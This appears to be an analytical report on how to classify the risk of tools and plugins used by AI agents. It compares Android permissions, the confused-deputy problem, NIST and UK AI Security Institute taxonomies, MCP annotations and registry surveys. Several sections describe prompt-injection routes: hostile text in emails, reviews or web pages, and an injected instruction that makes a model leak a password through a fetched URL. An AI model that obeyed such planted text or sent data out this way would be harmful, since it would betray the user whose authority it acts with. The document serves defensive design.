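An app store reviewer can learn what an app does by reading or running its code, and the same tap will usually have the same effect next week. A plugin's code determines only what happens after a model calls it. Whether the model calls it depends on how the model interprets a description written in ordinary language. In 2023, when users asked specifically for the shop Tira, ChatGPT sent their requests to another company's plugin that also offered Tira's goods. A different model might have chosen correctly with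 the same two plugins installed.

Reviewers have to examine a plugin's description as carefully as its code. They also can't base its risk class on the developer's intended use. If a reminder tool accepts any recipient and any text, the model can use it to write to strangers, so it belongs in the same class as other tools that can do so.

On a phone, the user normally opens the app and knows what they have just asked it to do, so a request for the microphone makes sense after they press the button to send a voice message. An agent chooses when to call a tool and what to put in the call. It may do so an hour into a job, using a tool the user has forgotten installing. A permission prompt at that point is more like the background activity that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded than like the microphone request.

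The user learns too little from the tool's name in such a case. "Transfer money" could mean this month's rent or the user's savings, so the prompt has to show the amount and the recipient. Whoever assigns the class should also assume that the model will sometimes call the tool at the wrong moment or with the wrong inputs, since a mistaken call takes effect without a tap from the user.

Android enforces its permissions, so an app without permission to read contacts can't read them. A plugin's label may be only its author's statement. A developer of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool read-only and write code that deletes files, and the label won't stop it. When the MCP maintainers were first discussing such labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use information it couldn't trust. They decided to call the labels hints and require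 hosts to distrust them unless the server is trusted. The maintainers point to sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

According to the maintainers, most hosts trust a server once a user has installed it. They rely heavily on one decision at installation, as Android did before version 6.0, and the 2012 study found that most people paid little attention to that decision.

A classification should therefore record whether anything enforces a tool's limits. Suppose a plugin reads a user's email. If the email provider has issued it a login that permits only reading, the plugin can't delete messages, whatever its author wrote. If it has full access and is merely labeled read-only, it could. The restricted login is enough to classify a plugin as read-only, but a label should be enough only if the host has some other good reason to trust the author. A label that warns of danger is easier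 to believe, because authors rarely gain from making their tools look worse than they are.

An ordinary app also treats the content it displays as data, so a hostile restaurant review in a travel app can't change what the app does unless the app has a bug. When a tool returns the same review to a model, the review can act as a prompt injection. Android's levels don't cover this danger because they classify what an app may do to the phone, not what its content may do to whoever reads it. Android now treats internet access as a normal permission and grants it without asking the user. For an agent, internet access can bring in an attacker's instructions and provide a way to send private data out.

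Copying Android's permission levels unchanged would put a tool that fetches web pages at the same level as one that changes the wallpaper. A plugin scheme needs to account for whether strangers can write any part of a tool's output. An attacker can insert very little through a tool that returns a temperature as a number, but can insert as much text as the review site allows through one that returns restaurant reviews.

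### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers described this kind of danger as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the idea to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, and could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could store statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

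By Hardy's account, the compiler had authority from the customer to write the notes and from Tymshare to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Tymshare could have made the compiler reject the billing file by name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the check whenever a new one appeared. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the file that was to receive the notes, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because no customer had one.

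The same problem appeared on phones. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) examined 872 Android apps and found that 320 of them, or 37%, both held significant permissions and accepted messages from other apps in a way that put them at risk. It then looked for actual flaws in the apps that came with the phone and found 15, in five apps. For example, an app needed a dangerous permission to turn on location tracking directly, but any app could send the Settings app a message telling it to do so, because Settings had the permission and didn't check which app had sent the message.

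Felt and colleagues also built a defence. When an app receives a message from a less privileged one, the operating system reduces the recipient's permissions so that the sender can't use it to do things the sender isn't permitted to do. This stopped all the attacks they had found, though they expected some apps would have to request more permissions to keep working. The underlying problem has persisted. *FReD* reports that a later search of three devices running Android 10, released in 2019, found 12 confused deputies that ordinary apps could reach.

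A model with tools is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the user's authority while reading text from people who don't have it. The NCSC recommends treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record adds that the traditional remedies for confused deputies don't apply to language models.

That is true of remedies that depend on the deputy. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler wrote the notes and which wrote the statistics, so they could have specified the authority for each. Nobody can do this for a model's tool call, because the user's request and a stranger's text may both have shaped it, and the model can't reliably separate them. Limits set outside the model still help. If an agent's task is to summarise today's email, the host can let it read today's messages but not send anything. A hostile message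 might still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises developers to try to reduce both the risk and the impact of an injection without counting on a fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. Because a language model with tools can act as a confused deputy, one way to classify a tool is to ask what a stranger could do with it by choosing its inputs. With a calendar tool that only adds private reminders, a stranger could play a prank. If the tool can also invite other people, a stranger could use the invitation to send those people information from the user's files.

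### A difference of kind or of degree

Defenders of the app-store comparison can reply that phones never fully met these assumptions either. Solanki and colleagues note that apps can load new code while running, which hides it from anyone who examines the app beforehand. In 2011, Felt, Chin and colleagues found that 61% of 900 apps used reflection, which lets a program select which function to call while it runs. In 12% of the apps, Stowaway could not determine what all of those calls would do. Apps have always done a good deal without the user's involvement, as the field study showed. Android's enforcement is also limited to the phone, so once a user has let an app read the contact list, Android can't control what the developer does with a copy on another computer.

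The reply succeeds for most of the differences. App reviewers also face behaviour they can't fully predict, and plugin hosts can enforce more than most of them do now. A host that runs plugin code in a sandbox, issues logins with limited permissions and shows the user the inputs of each important call would come fairly close to the protection a phone provides. These are large differences of degree. A remote plugin keeps much more of its behaviour out of sight than a typical app does.

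The effect of tool output on the model is different in kind, at least for agents as developers build them today. Each confused deputy found on Android was a flaw in a particular program that a programmer could repair. Google confirmed and fixed several of those that Felt, Wang and colleagues reported. Once Settings checks a message's sender, rewording the message won't help an attacker. Developers have no equivalent check to add to a model. Training may teach it to ignore one wording, but an attacker can try another. If the NCSC is right that models are inherently confusable, patching individual cases will not remove the weakness.

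Hosts could narrow this gap by using one model to read outside text and a separate one, which never sees that text, to choose the tool calls. An attacker could then still corrupt a summary or a value, but could not directly choose the next action. Until hosts commonly work this way, a plugin scheme can copy Android's practice of attaching a rule to each level, but it needs its own way to account for how exposure to untrusted text affects a tool's level.

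### Package registries and browser extensions

Another precedent is package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where programmers get ready-made components. Anyone can publish there, generally without prior review. A component usually runs with all the authority of the program that includes it, and no prompt appears when it reads a file. Android Developers similarly warns app makers that when they include someone else's library, their app also takes on the library's permission requirements.

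This is a better guide than the app store for plugins that run without a sandbox. If a user starts an MCP server on a laptop, or lets an agent run a skill's script there, the code can usually access whatever the user's account can. A tool described as a unit converter may have access to the user's saved passwords. Its risk class should reflect that access until a sandbox removes it, and should also account for any third-party components in the tool.

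The lockfiles that programmers use with registries are also worth copying. A lockfile records the exact version of each component and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, so the next installation fetches the same code or fails. A lockfile for plugins would tie each risk class to the version that somebody examined. It wouldn't improve the examination, and it can't cover a remote server, whose operator can change the code without sending anyone a new version. Registries are also designed for programmers, who can at least in principle read what they install, while many people who add a plugin to a chat app can't.

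Browser extensions also resemble agents more closely in how much they can reach at once. Browsers normally stop code from one site from reading the content of another, but an extension with permission to read and change every page works across that barrier. It can read the user's bank and email pages while they are logged in, as well as pages that strangers have written. An agent with several plugins has similar access to the user's accounts. In both cases the danger comes from the combined access, which a list of the software's separate functions doesn't show.

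Chrome, Google's browser, offers extensions a narrower permission. The extension gets access to the current tab only when the user clicks on the extension, and loses it when the user moves to another site or closes the tab. A host could similarly give a tool access to one document when the user attaches it, and end that access when the task is done. This would put the tool in a lower risk class than one with a permanent connection to the whole document store, even if both could perform the same operations.

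Chrome also requires an extension's program code to be in the package that the store reviews, although the extension may still fetch data from elsewhere. This rule works well enough for ordinary software, but it works poorly for a skill that tells the agent to read a web page and follow the instructions on it. Even after the store had reviewed every file in the skill, the page's owner could change the agent's behaviour by editing the page. A reviewer should class such a skill as one that takes instructions from outside, however harmless its own files look.

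Remote MCP servers fit none of these precedents well. Their code runs on the provider's computers, where a phone's sandbox, a lockfile or a browser's controls cannot constrain it. They are more like a website that the user has authorised to act on their account with another company. The host can decide what to send the server, and the other company can limit what the login permits. A remote server's risk class can be based on those two limits with some confidence, but on little else that the host can check.

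## Choose the properties that set a tool's class

Anyone who sorts tools has to decide which properties count. NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the maintainers of MCP have each published a choice, and four ordinary tools show how these choices differ. The tool search_emails returns messages from the user's mailbox, and fetch_web_page returns the text at any public web address. The model can write to any recipient with send_email and remove any file on the user's disk with delete_file.

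### Seven approaches from one workshop

The experts at NIST's workshop proposed seven ways to sort tools, each starting from a different question:

- Functionality: what actions does the tool make possible?
- Access patterns: can the tool reach outside resources, and can it have write permission?
- Risk: how severe are the possible harms, how much does the tool contribute to them, and can anyone reverse the effects?
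- Reliability: does the tool work consistently, and can a given model use it consistently?
- Modality: does the model operate the tool through plain text, robot commands or some other form?
- Monitoring: do existing logs show what the tool did, or does someone need a new way to observe it?
- Autonomy: how far can the agent use the tool at its own discretion?

Only some of these questions have the same answer wherever the tool runs. The definition of delete_file shows that it removes files and needs write permission. The harm it could do depends on whether the disk has a backup, and its reliability depends partly on how often the model picks the wrong file. Autonomy is hardly a property of the tool because, as Stein points out, it comes from how developers configure the agent. The same coding agent, with the same tools, can work through many steps from one prompt or stop to ask at each step.

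A catalogue can therefore record function and access with some confidence, but it has to leave autonomy to the host. Some participants suggested crossing several approaches, since one can inform another. NIST worked out two of them as examples. The taxonomy by function has eleven types of tool:

| Purpose | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, internet search, reading a screen |
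| Reasoning | Planning | Breaking a task into steps |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Calculators, scratchpads, simulations |
| Reasoning | Resource management | Memory |
| Action | Authentication | Logins, CAPTCHAs, wallets |
| Action | Computer use | Operating a website or an application |
| Action | Running code | Code interpreters, file operations |
| Action | Software extensions | Calendars, social media |
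| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arms, laboratory equipment |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls |
| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, other companies' agents |

This is a good way for a developer to describe what an agent can do, but a poor guide to risk, because tools of one type can differ so much. Both search_emails and fetch_web_page are sensors, although only search_emails gives access to the user's private email. delete_file falls under "running code", along with tools that can run any program. The list doesn't mention email, so send_email could be a software extension or a human interaction. NIST acknowledges that developers can constrain tools within a type to different degrees, for example by filtering search results to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

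The taxonomy by access crosses a tool's permissions with its environment:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a set of stored documents | Using one application through its interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Using a browser | Operating a whole computer |

This grid separates a web fetch from a search of in-house documents, but deciding which environments to trust is difficult. For example, search_emails is a read-only tool, but the mailbox it reads is untrusted for the purposes of prompt injection. Although the mailbox belongs to the user and sits behind a password, anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

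"Environment" also covers both where a tool's text comes from and where its effects go, and a single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" can't record both. For example, send_email returns little more than a confirmation, so almost nothing hostile can reach the model, but the message may go to a stranger. NIST invites others to add finer grades of trust and of write permission, and splitting the environment into source and destination would be a useful first step.

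### Generality and stakes

Stein's scheme for the UK AI Security Institute, published in March 2026, uses the division into perception, reasoning and action under the name "direct impact". It adds four attributes: how general a tool is, what kind of work it supports, where people use it, and whether an AI system helped to write it. The last two matter mainly for public oversight, since a file deletion, for example, does the same damage in any country.

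A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as a single company's ticket search, while a general-purpose tool works in an unconstrained one, such as the open web or a whole computer. Stein combines this distinction with a tool's direct impact. For example, sending cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase is a narrow action, and moving the mouse on someone's computer is a general one. In Stein's view, general-purpose action tools add most to what an agent can do, followed by narrow-purpose action tools and then by tools for perception or reasoning.

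Generality is a useful addition because a more general tool's use is harder to predict. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, as Stein notes, but a browser can download a file the user needs or malware. A low generality rating doesn't make a tool safe, though, since the cryptocurrency tool's transfers may be irreversible.

Stein assigns generality to a whole MCP server because its tools usually share one environment. This saves work in a large survey, but it is too coarse for a host, since a calculator on the same server as fetch_web_page would count as general-purpose.

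To rate each tool's stakes, Stein used a model to pick the closest of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each task is linked to one or more occupations, and each occupation has a score from a survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. A score below 50 out of 100 counts as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

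The trouble is that the score describes an occupation and not the tool. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* reproduces the survey ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, which one can convert to a scale of 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (rating − 1) ÷ 4

Bicycle repairers have a rating of 4.79, or about 95 out of 100, compared with 94 for chief executives and 39 for software developers. The repairers may well be right about their work, since a badly fitted brake can kill someone. But if the model matched a tool to bicycle repair, the tool would be classed as high-stakes even if it only looked up the price of an inner tube. A tool that released new code to every customer would be classed as low-stakes if the model matched it to software development.

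Stein's own examples raise similar doubts. Stein lists grading students in bulk as a low-stakes action, although the stakes might be high for a student who gets the wrong grade. In high-stakes occupations, Stein finds that tools usually support the less consequential tasks. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A note to one of the study's charts calls the absolute values of the scores "meaningless and imprecise", which is hard to reconcile with fixed limits at 50 and 75.

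These weaknesses are tolerable for Stein's purpose. To find out whether agents are moving into finance, a researcher needs a rough measure that a program can apply to a very large number of tools, and many of the errors on single tools may cancel out. That cancellation doesn't help a host that has to decide about one tool. Stein suggests that future work separate actions by duration, reversibility, consequences and how much they modify, possibly with different measures for each sector. These properties would suit a host much better than the occupation score does because they belong to the action itself.

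### The four annotations in MCP

The MCP annotations are the only one of the three schemes that travels with the tool, as up to four yes-or-no labels in its definition. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference for programmers, gives their meanings and defaults, and the maintainers' March post gives an example of how a host might use each:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a host |
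|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted text if true |

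The labels destructiveHint and idempotentHint apply only to tools that are not read-only. A web search tool is open-world, but a tool that stores the model's own notes is not.

The defaults are cautious. If an author leaves out all four labels, a host should assume that the tool can change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. The host should therefore treat an unlabelled calculator like an unlabelled tool that wipes disks. This is inconvenient for the calculator's author, who can fix it by adding labels, but it is much safer than assuming that unlabelled tools are harmless. The Model Context Protocol maintainers admit that hosts vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. Authors may also label their tools inaccurately.

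The Model Context Protocol maintainers test a new annotation by asking whether a host would do anything differently because of it, and each of the four labels passes. They also ask whether an annotation is useful only if the host trusts its author, whether a private field would work instead, whether the annotation helps a host reason about tools in combination, and whether it is really a hint or something that needs enforcement. A read-only label is useful only if the host trusts its author, but a display title is useful even from an unknown author, because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen.

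The test also helps with the other two schemes. A label for modality fails because it would rarely change what a host does. A label for the stakes of an occupation does little better, since it is unclear what a host should do differently for a tool that chief executives use. A label for tools that return text from strangers passes easily, because the host could require more approvals once the model had read that text.

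MCP may get more labels. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project chartered a group to study them. The group's open questions include whether to keep a few well-defined hints or allow a richer vocabulary, and whether a label could change between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four annotations in July's revision of the standard.

### Where the three schemes disagree

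None of the three publishers has rated exactly these four tools, so the following entries apply their definitions:

| Tool | NIST's access grid | AI Security Institute | MCP annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_emails | Read only; trusted or untrusted | Perception, narrow | Read-only; open or closed world |
| fetch_web_page | Read only; untrusted | Perception, general | Read-only; open world |
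| send_email | Constrained write; trusted or untrusted | Action, narrow | Not read-only; arguably not destructive; not idempotent; open world |
| delete_file | Constrained write; trusted | Action, general | Not read-only; destructive; idempotent; closed world |

Two of the MCP entries closely resemble examples in guides for programmers. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations* labels a tool that gets stock prices from an outside service as read-only and open-world. The web framework Nuxt labels a tool that deletes a user's account as destructive, idempotent and closed-world.

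The Institute's column leaves out stakes because a tool's definition doesn't determine them. Stein lists file editing as a medium-stakes task and a Google Workspace server that manages permissions and sends emails as high-stakes. On that basis, send_email would rank above delete_file. But delete_file would get the same rating whether it deleted an old draft or the only copy of a company's accounts.

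The most important disagreement is over fetch_web_page. Classifying the tool by write access alone makes it look harmless, and classifying it by direct impact puts it under perception. Like Android's treatment of internet access, both ratings leave out the risk from untrusted text on the page. NIST's grid includes this risk under the environment, and MCP includes it under openWorldHint. In the Institute's scheme, only generality reflects the risk, and only indirectly, because it measures the range of places a tool can reach rather than who writes the text there.

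Many researchers still treat tools that only read data as safe. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts tools into three tiers by keyword and puts all search and retrieval in the lowest. Of its 968 tools, 920 (95%) are in that tier, 27 are in the middle one and 21 are in the highest. This scheme can identify the few tools that run commands or delete accounts, but it can't help a host decide which of the 920 might feed an attacker's instructions to the model.

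The ratings for search_emails may be the most misleading of all. The tool can return both private data and strangers' text, yet every scheme allows an honest author to give it the mildest labels available, because it is read-only, works through one narrow interface, and searches a mailbox that many people would call a trusted, closed world. *Recursive Governance* (2026) makes the same mistake in numbers, giving a read of internal data a weight of 0.5 and a read from an outside service a weight of 1.0. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest treating anything the tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted text. For a mailbox, that should include every message from outside the organisation.

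There is also no agreement on whether it is worse to send an email or delete a file. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". An email adds a message to someone's inbox and removes nothing, so a developer could honestly set destructiveHint to false for send_email, and a host that relied on this label would show no warning. A broader definition, under which a tool is destructive if its effects are hard to undo, would cover both sending emails and deleting files.

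Newer severity scales disagree on whether sending an email or deleting a file is more severe. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) has four tiers, from R0 to R3, and puts an email to an outside recipient at R2 and permanent deletion of a file at R3. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reverses the order. Deleting a file is level 3 because the loss is irreversible but local, while an email to an outsider can reach level 4. *Recursive Governance* would give both tools the top weight of 5.0, provided the file has no backup, because both would be irreversible writes. *RATION* (2026) doesn't rank them. It labels a tool "write" if it changes or removes stored data and "execute" if it starts an interaction with an outside party, so delete_file is a write tool and send_email is an execute tool.

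These scales combine two properties, how hard an effect is to reverse and how far it reaches, but weight them differently. Either weighting can be right. A hospital with good backups should worry more about an email containing patients' records than about deletion, while a photographer with one hard disk should worry more about deletion. Each can apply its own weights only if a catalogue records both properties, because the properties can't be recovered from the final level alone.

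### Why "reversible" is not one scale

Reversibility itself turns out to consist of several properties. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list five that matter when an agent's job goes wrong halfway:

- Idempotence: repeating the operation has no further effect.
- Invertibility: another operation can undo it.
- Control over timing: the caller can hold the effect back before the outside world sees it.
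- Determinism: the same call always has the same effect.
- Commutativity: the operation and another one give the same result in either order.

Two simple operations show that these properties don't rise and fall together. Suppose a counter stands at x and a tool adds 1 to it. Calling the tool twice gives x + 2, so the operation isn't idempotent. But additions commute:

(x + 1) + 5 = (x + 5) + 1

Deleting a file is the reverse. It is idempotent because deleting the file again changes nothing. However, it doesn't commute with other operations on the same file. If an agent copies the file and then deletes it, the copy survives, but if it deletes the file first, there is nothing left to copy. Neither tool is safer in every respect, so no single scale can rank both correctly.

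The difference matters when a connection fails. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent pays an invoice and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and pays twice. A host could safely retry delete_file after a lost confirmation, unless someone had since saved a new file under the same name. Retrying send_email might send a second copy. A cautious agent that tries to reverse an unconfirmed payment can also cause harm, because the refund is a mistake if the payment never went through.

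Even when every call succeeds, the result may be impossible to undo. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip, which books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time and exceeds the budget. It cancels the hotel but still has a non-refundable flight. If the airline's tool had offered a quote or a hold that expires, the agent could have checked the total before booking or let the seat go afterwards. A booking tool with such a hold belongs in a lower risk class than one that can only buy, even though both can produce the same ticket.

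An undo can also come too late. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Similarly, some mail systems can recall a message, but the recipient may already have read it. A tool whose effects reach other people should therefore count as hard to undo even if it has an undo function.

Only some of the five properties belong in a tool's class. Invertibility and control over timing clearly do, because a host could ask for consent before an irreversible call or hold a message for a minute before sending it. The host can use idempotence to decide whether to retry a call. Determinism matters less for consent, though a tool that runs on a language model may do something different the second time it is called.

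Commutativity is a relation between two operations, so a label for one tool can't capture it. It may also depend on circumstances. Two $60 withdrawals from an account that holds $200 can go in either order, but if the account holds $100, the order decides which one fails.

Of these five properties, the MCP annotations directly address idempotence, but only roughly. The hint indicates that repeating a call is safe but, as Trofimov and Novikov note, it doesn't supply a key that would let the server recognise two requests as the same one. No annotation shows whether an undo exists or whether the host can hold an effect back. A tool's author can explain these properties in its description, but then each host has to get the information tool by tool.

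### From properties to a class

Two calls to one tool can carry very different risks. *Do I Need the Cloud?* assigns its tiers to the call, including its inputs, for this reason. A narrow read is R0 there, but a bulk export through the same tool can rank much higher. Just as a catalogue should assume a risky setting, it should assume the riskiest call that the tool accepts:

class of a tool = highest class of any call it accepts

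The host has access to the actual inputs, so it might let the agent email the user's own address freely but ask the user before emailing anyone else. Tool authors can lower a tool's class in the catalogue by restricting the inputs it accepts. For example, a version of send_email that can write only to the user belongs in a much lower class than one that can write to anybody.

This works only if something enforces the narrower inputs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies a strict version of that principle, admitting a permission only if a company can issue a login for exactly that permission. It rejected a combined permission for internal search because no single login could provide it. It also separates reading from writing wherever their dangers differ. Reading mainly risks leaking data, while writing lets an attacker leave something behind or impersonate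 the user.

For the four tools, four questions capture most of what the three schemes record separately or miss:

| Tool | Can it return private data? | Can it return strangers' text? | Can it make changes that are hard to undo? | Can it send information out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_emails | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| fetch_web_page | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| send_email | No | No | Yes | Yes |
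| delete_file | No | No | Yes, without a backup | No |

Dividing these tools into reading and writing would put them in two groups. Here each tool has a different set of answers, and a host can act on each answer. The answers also show what two tools could do together, which a single risk level would hide.

The entries for fetch_web_page may be surprising because the tool is meant only for reading, yet it can also send data out and change things. To fetch a page, the host has to send the page's address to the site, and an attacker's instruction could make the model put a password or a customer's name in that address. The site's owner could then read it in the server's log. Occasionally a visit also changes something, as when the address is a link that confirms a booking. A read-only label describes the tool's purpose correctly but doesn't cover everything a model can do with it.

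Other settings will need other questions, and the maintainers' test is a good way to keep the list short. A bank should ask whether a tool can move money, and how much, because it would treat a tool with a €20 limit differently from one with no limit. The maker of a note-taking app doesn't need to ask this until someone offers a plugin that can make payments.

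## Label the tools and check the labels

Somebody has to answer those four questions for each tool before a host can act on the answers. The tool's author can declare them, a person or a model can infer them from the description, or a reviewer can look for them in the code. Declarations take almost no effort to collect. Reviewing the code takes the most work, but it can catch errors that can't be seen from the author's label and description.

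### What authors declare

A program can collect the declarations by asking each server for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Trofimov and Novikov did this for the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They queried all 9,234 servers with a remote address, and 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools. Of these, 26.0% had none of the four MCP annotations.

One publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Excluding Pipeworx raises the share of unannotated tools from 26.0% to 47.2%. The higher figure better describes how authors generally behave, because the lower one largely reflects Pipeworx's template.

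Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that an even higher share of tools, 58.8%, had no annotations. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that users install from npm and run on their own machines, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a login. Only 195 started, and the 58.8% is a share of their 2,766 tools.

The two studies sampled different servers, which is enough to explain the gap. Trofimov and Novikov could count only remote servers that answered, and Afsar could count only local ones that started, so neither figure describes the whole registry. The choice of servers matters even when the method stays the same. When Afsar ran the same program on a hand-picked list of well-known servers, 41.5% of the tools were unannotated. But popular servers aren't always better annotated. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating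 Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 100 popular servers from GitHub and found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Study | Servers | Tools | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote, reachable | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | Remote, reachable | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | Local, random draw | 2,766 | 58.8% |
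| Shi, Fu and colleagues | Popular on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

In Afsar's random sample, 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. Whether a label is missing therefore depends more on the server author's habits than on the tool.

Only 3.1% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census declared a destructive operation, and leaving out Pipeworx barely changes the figure. The share of tools that are actually destructive is probably higher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined every tool they could find in 40 code repositories from the registry and judged 319 of 1,519, or about a fifth, to be destructive. They used a broader definition than MCP's, which included sending messages and running arbitrary commands, and they sampled different servers, but those differences probably don't explain all of the sevenfold gap.

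A missing label does no harm if the host treats an unlabelled tool as the riskiest kind, as the MCP defaults require. Wrongly labelling a tool harmless is more dangerous. Among the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' search program flagged, about 5.4% were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. The share rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers added tools that the program missed. Some developers may have labelled their tools honestly, since MCP defines actions that only add something, such as sending an email, as non-destructive.

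### What an untrusted label is worth

Justin Spahr-Summers had doubts about untrusted annotations. While the Model Context Protocol's designers were drafting the annotations, Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title. The protocol's maintainers settled for having hosts distrust annotations by default and let each host decide how much weight to give them.

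Hosmer's rule would not reduce safety for a host that follows the cautious defaults, since a warning from the author adds nothing to them. It would be less convenient, though, because honest authors could no longer get harmless tools into a lower class.

The maintainers argue for keeping the labels because a hint that isn't fully reliable can still be useful if the host checks it against other information. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the labels and can set rules based on them. When a stranger runs the server, a reviewer can still test the labels. If the author has labelled a tool read-only but its code deletes files, the reviewer has reason to doubt the labels on the author's other tools.

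Catalogue maintainers can therefore raise a tool's risk class because of any author's label, but they should require other evidence before lowering it because of a label from an author they don't know.

### Labels from the description

Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the tools in the AI Security Institute study from their public documentation. To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Eight labelled 100 tools each and six labelled 100 servers each. They didn't see the model's answers, which is a stricter test than asking people whether a model's answer is acceptable.

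| Question | Item | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact (perception, reasoning or action) | Tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Direct impact | Server | 78% | 0.5 |
| Task domain (12 kinds of work) | Tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Task domain | Server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Generality (narrow or general) | Server | 72% | 0.3 |

The percentages look similar, but the kappas differ widely. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what one would expect by chance:

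kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Yao and colleagues' study makes a good worked example. Two models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, read the code of 366 tools and separately decided whether each was destructive. They agreed on 89% of the tools, with a kappa of 0.70. Rearranging the formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

chance agreement = (0.89 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.63

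Chance agreement is this high because 269 of the 366 sampled tools (73%) were destructive in the final count. Two coders who each labeled a random 73% of the tools destructive would agree on about 61% of them (0.73² + 0.27²), and rounding can account for the rest. The models beat chance by 26 percentage points, which is 70% of the maximum possible gain of 37 points.

The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two people label 100 tools, each marks three as destructive, and only one tool is on both lists. They agree on 96 tools, but kappa is only 0.31. A host that relied on the 96% would miss that the two people mostly disagree about which tools are destructive.

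Stein's result for generality has a similar weakness. The model labelled 85.7% of all tools narrow. If the sampled servers had a similar mix, someone who answered "narrow" every time would have matched the model more often than the experts did. We can calculate chance agreement from Yao and colleagues' figures but not from Stein's, because Stein's percentages compare people with the model, while Stein describes the task-domain kappa as agreement among the people.

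The labels for direct impact are good enough to show whether action tools are becoming more common. They are less suitable for deciding whether a particular tool may run freely, because an expert would disagree with the model on about 190 of every 1,000 tools. The generality labels are too unreliable to base a rule on. Labels were less reliable with finer categories. When Stein's method chose among hundreds of kinds of work instead of 12, even two models agreed with each other less than 70% of the time.

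### What a description leaves out

No reader can recover information that a tool's description leaves out. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 65% of the descriptions in their sample stated only the tool's basic function, usually in a single sentence. Only 7% mentioned any security restriction or warned against misuse.

Markdownify, one server in their study, has a tool described as converting a web page to Markdown, a simple text format. The original code checked only that the model had supplied an address, so an attacker could have made the tool fetch pages on a private network that outsiders can't reach. The developers later restricted which addresses the tool could fetch, though a user objected that the restriction was easy to bypass. A labeller who read only the description would have had no reason to suspect that the tool could reach private pages.

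Searching for keywords misses even more. Yao and colleagues' program looked for tool names containing verbs such as "delete" or "send", and for a few other signs, such as a destructive annotation. Of the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories, it flagged 54 and missed 265 (83%). It listed 134 of the missed tools but found none of these signs in them. It didn't recognise the other 131 as tools, often because the developers registered them in an unusual way.

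A labeller therefore needs a complete list of tools before judging any of them. The surest way to get one is to ask a running server for its list. Better programs can find nearly all the tools from code alone. The program in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found 94% of the tools in 50 Python projects and all of those in 50 JavaScript and TypeScript projects.

### When the code does something else

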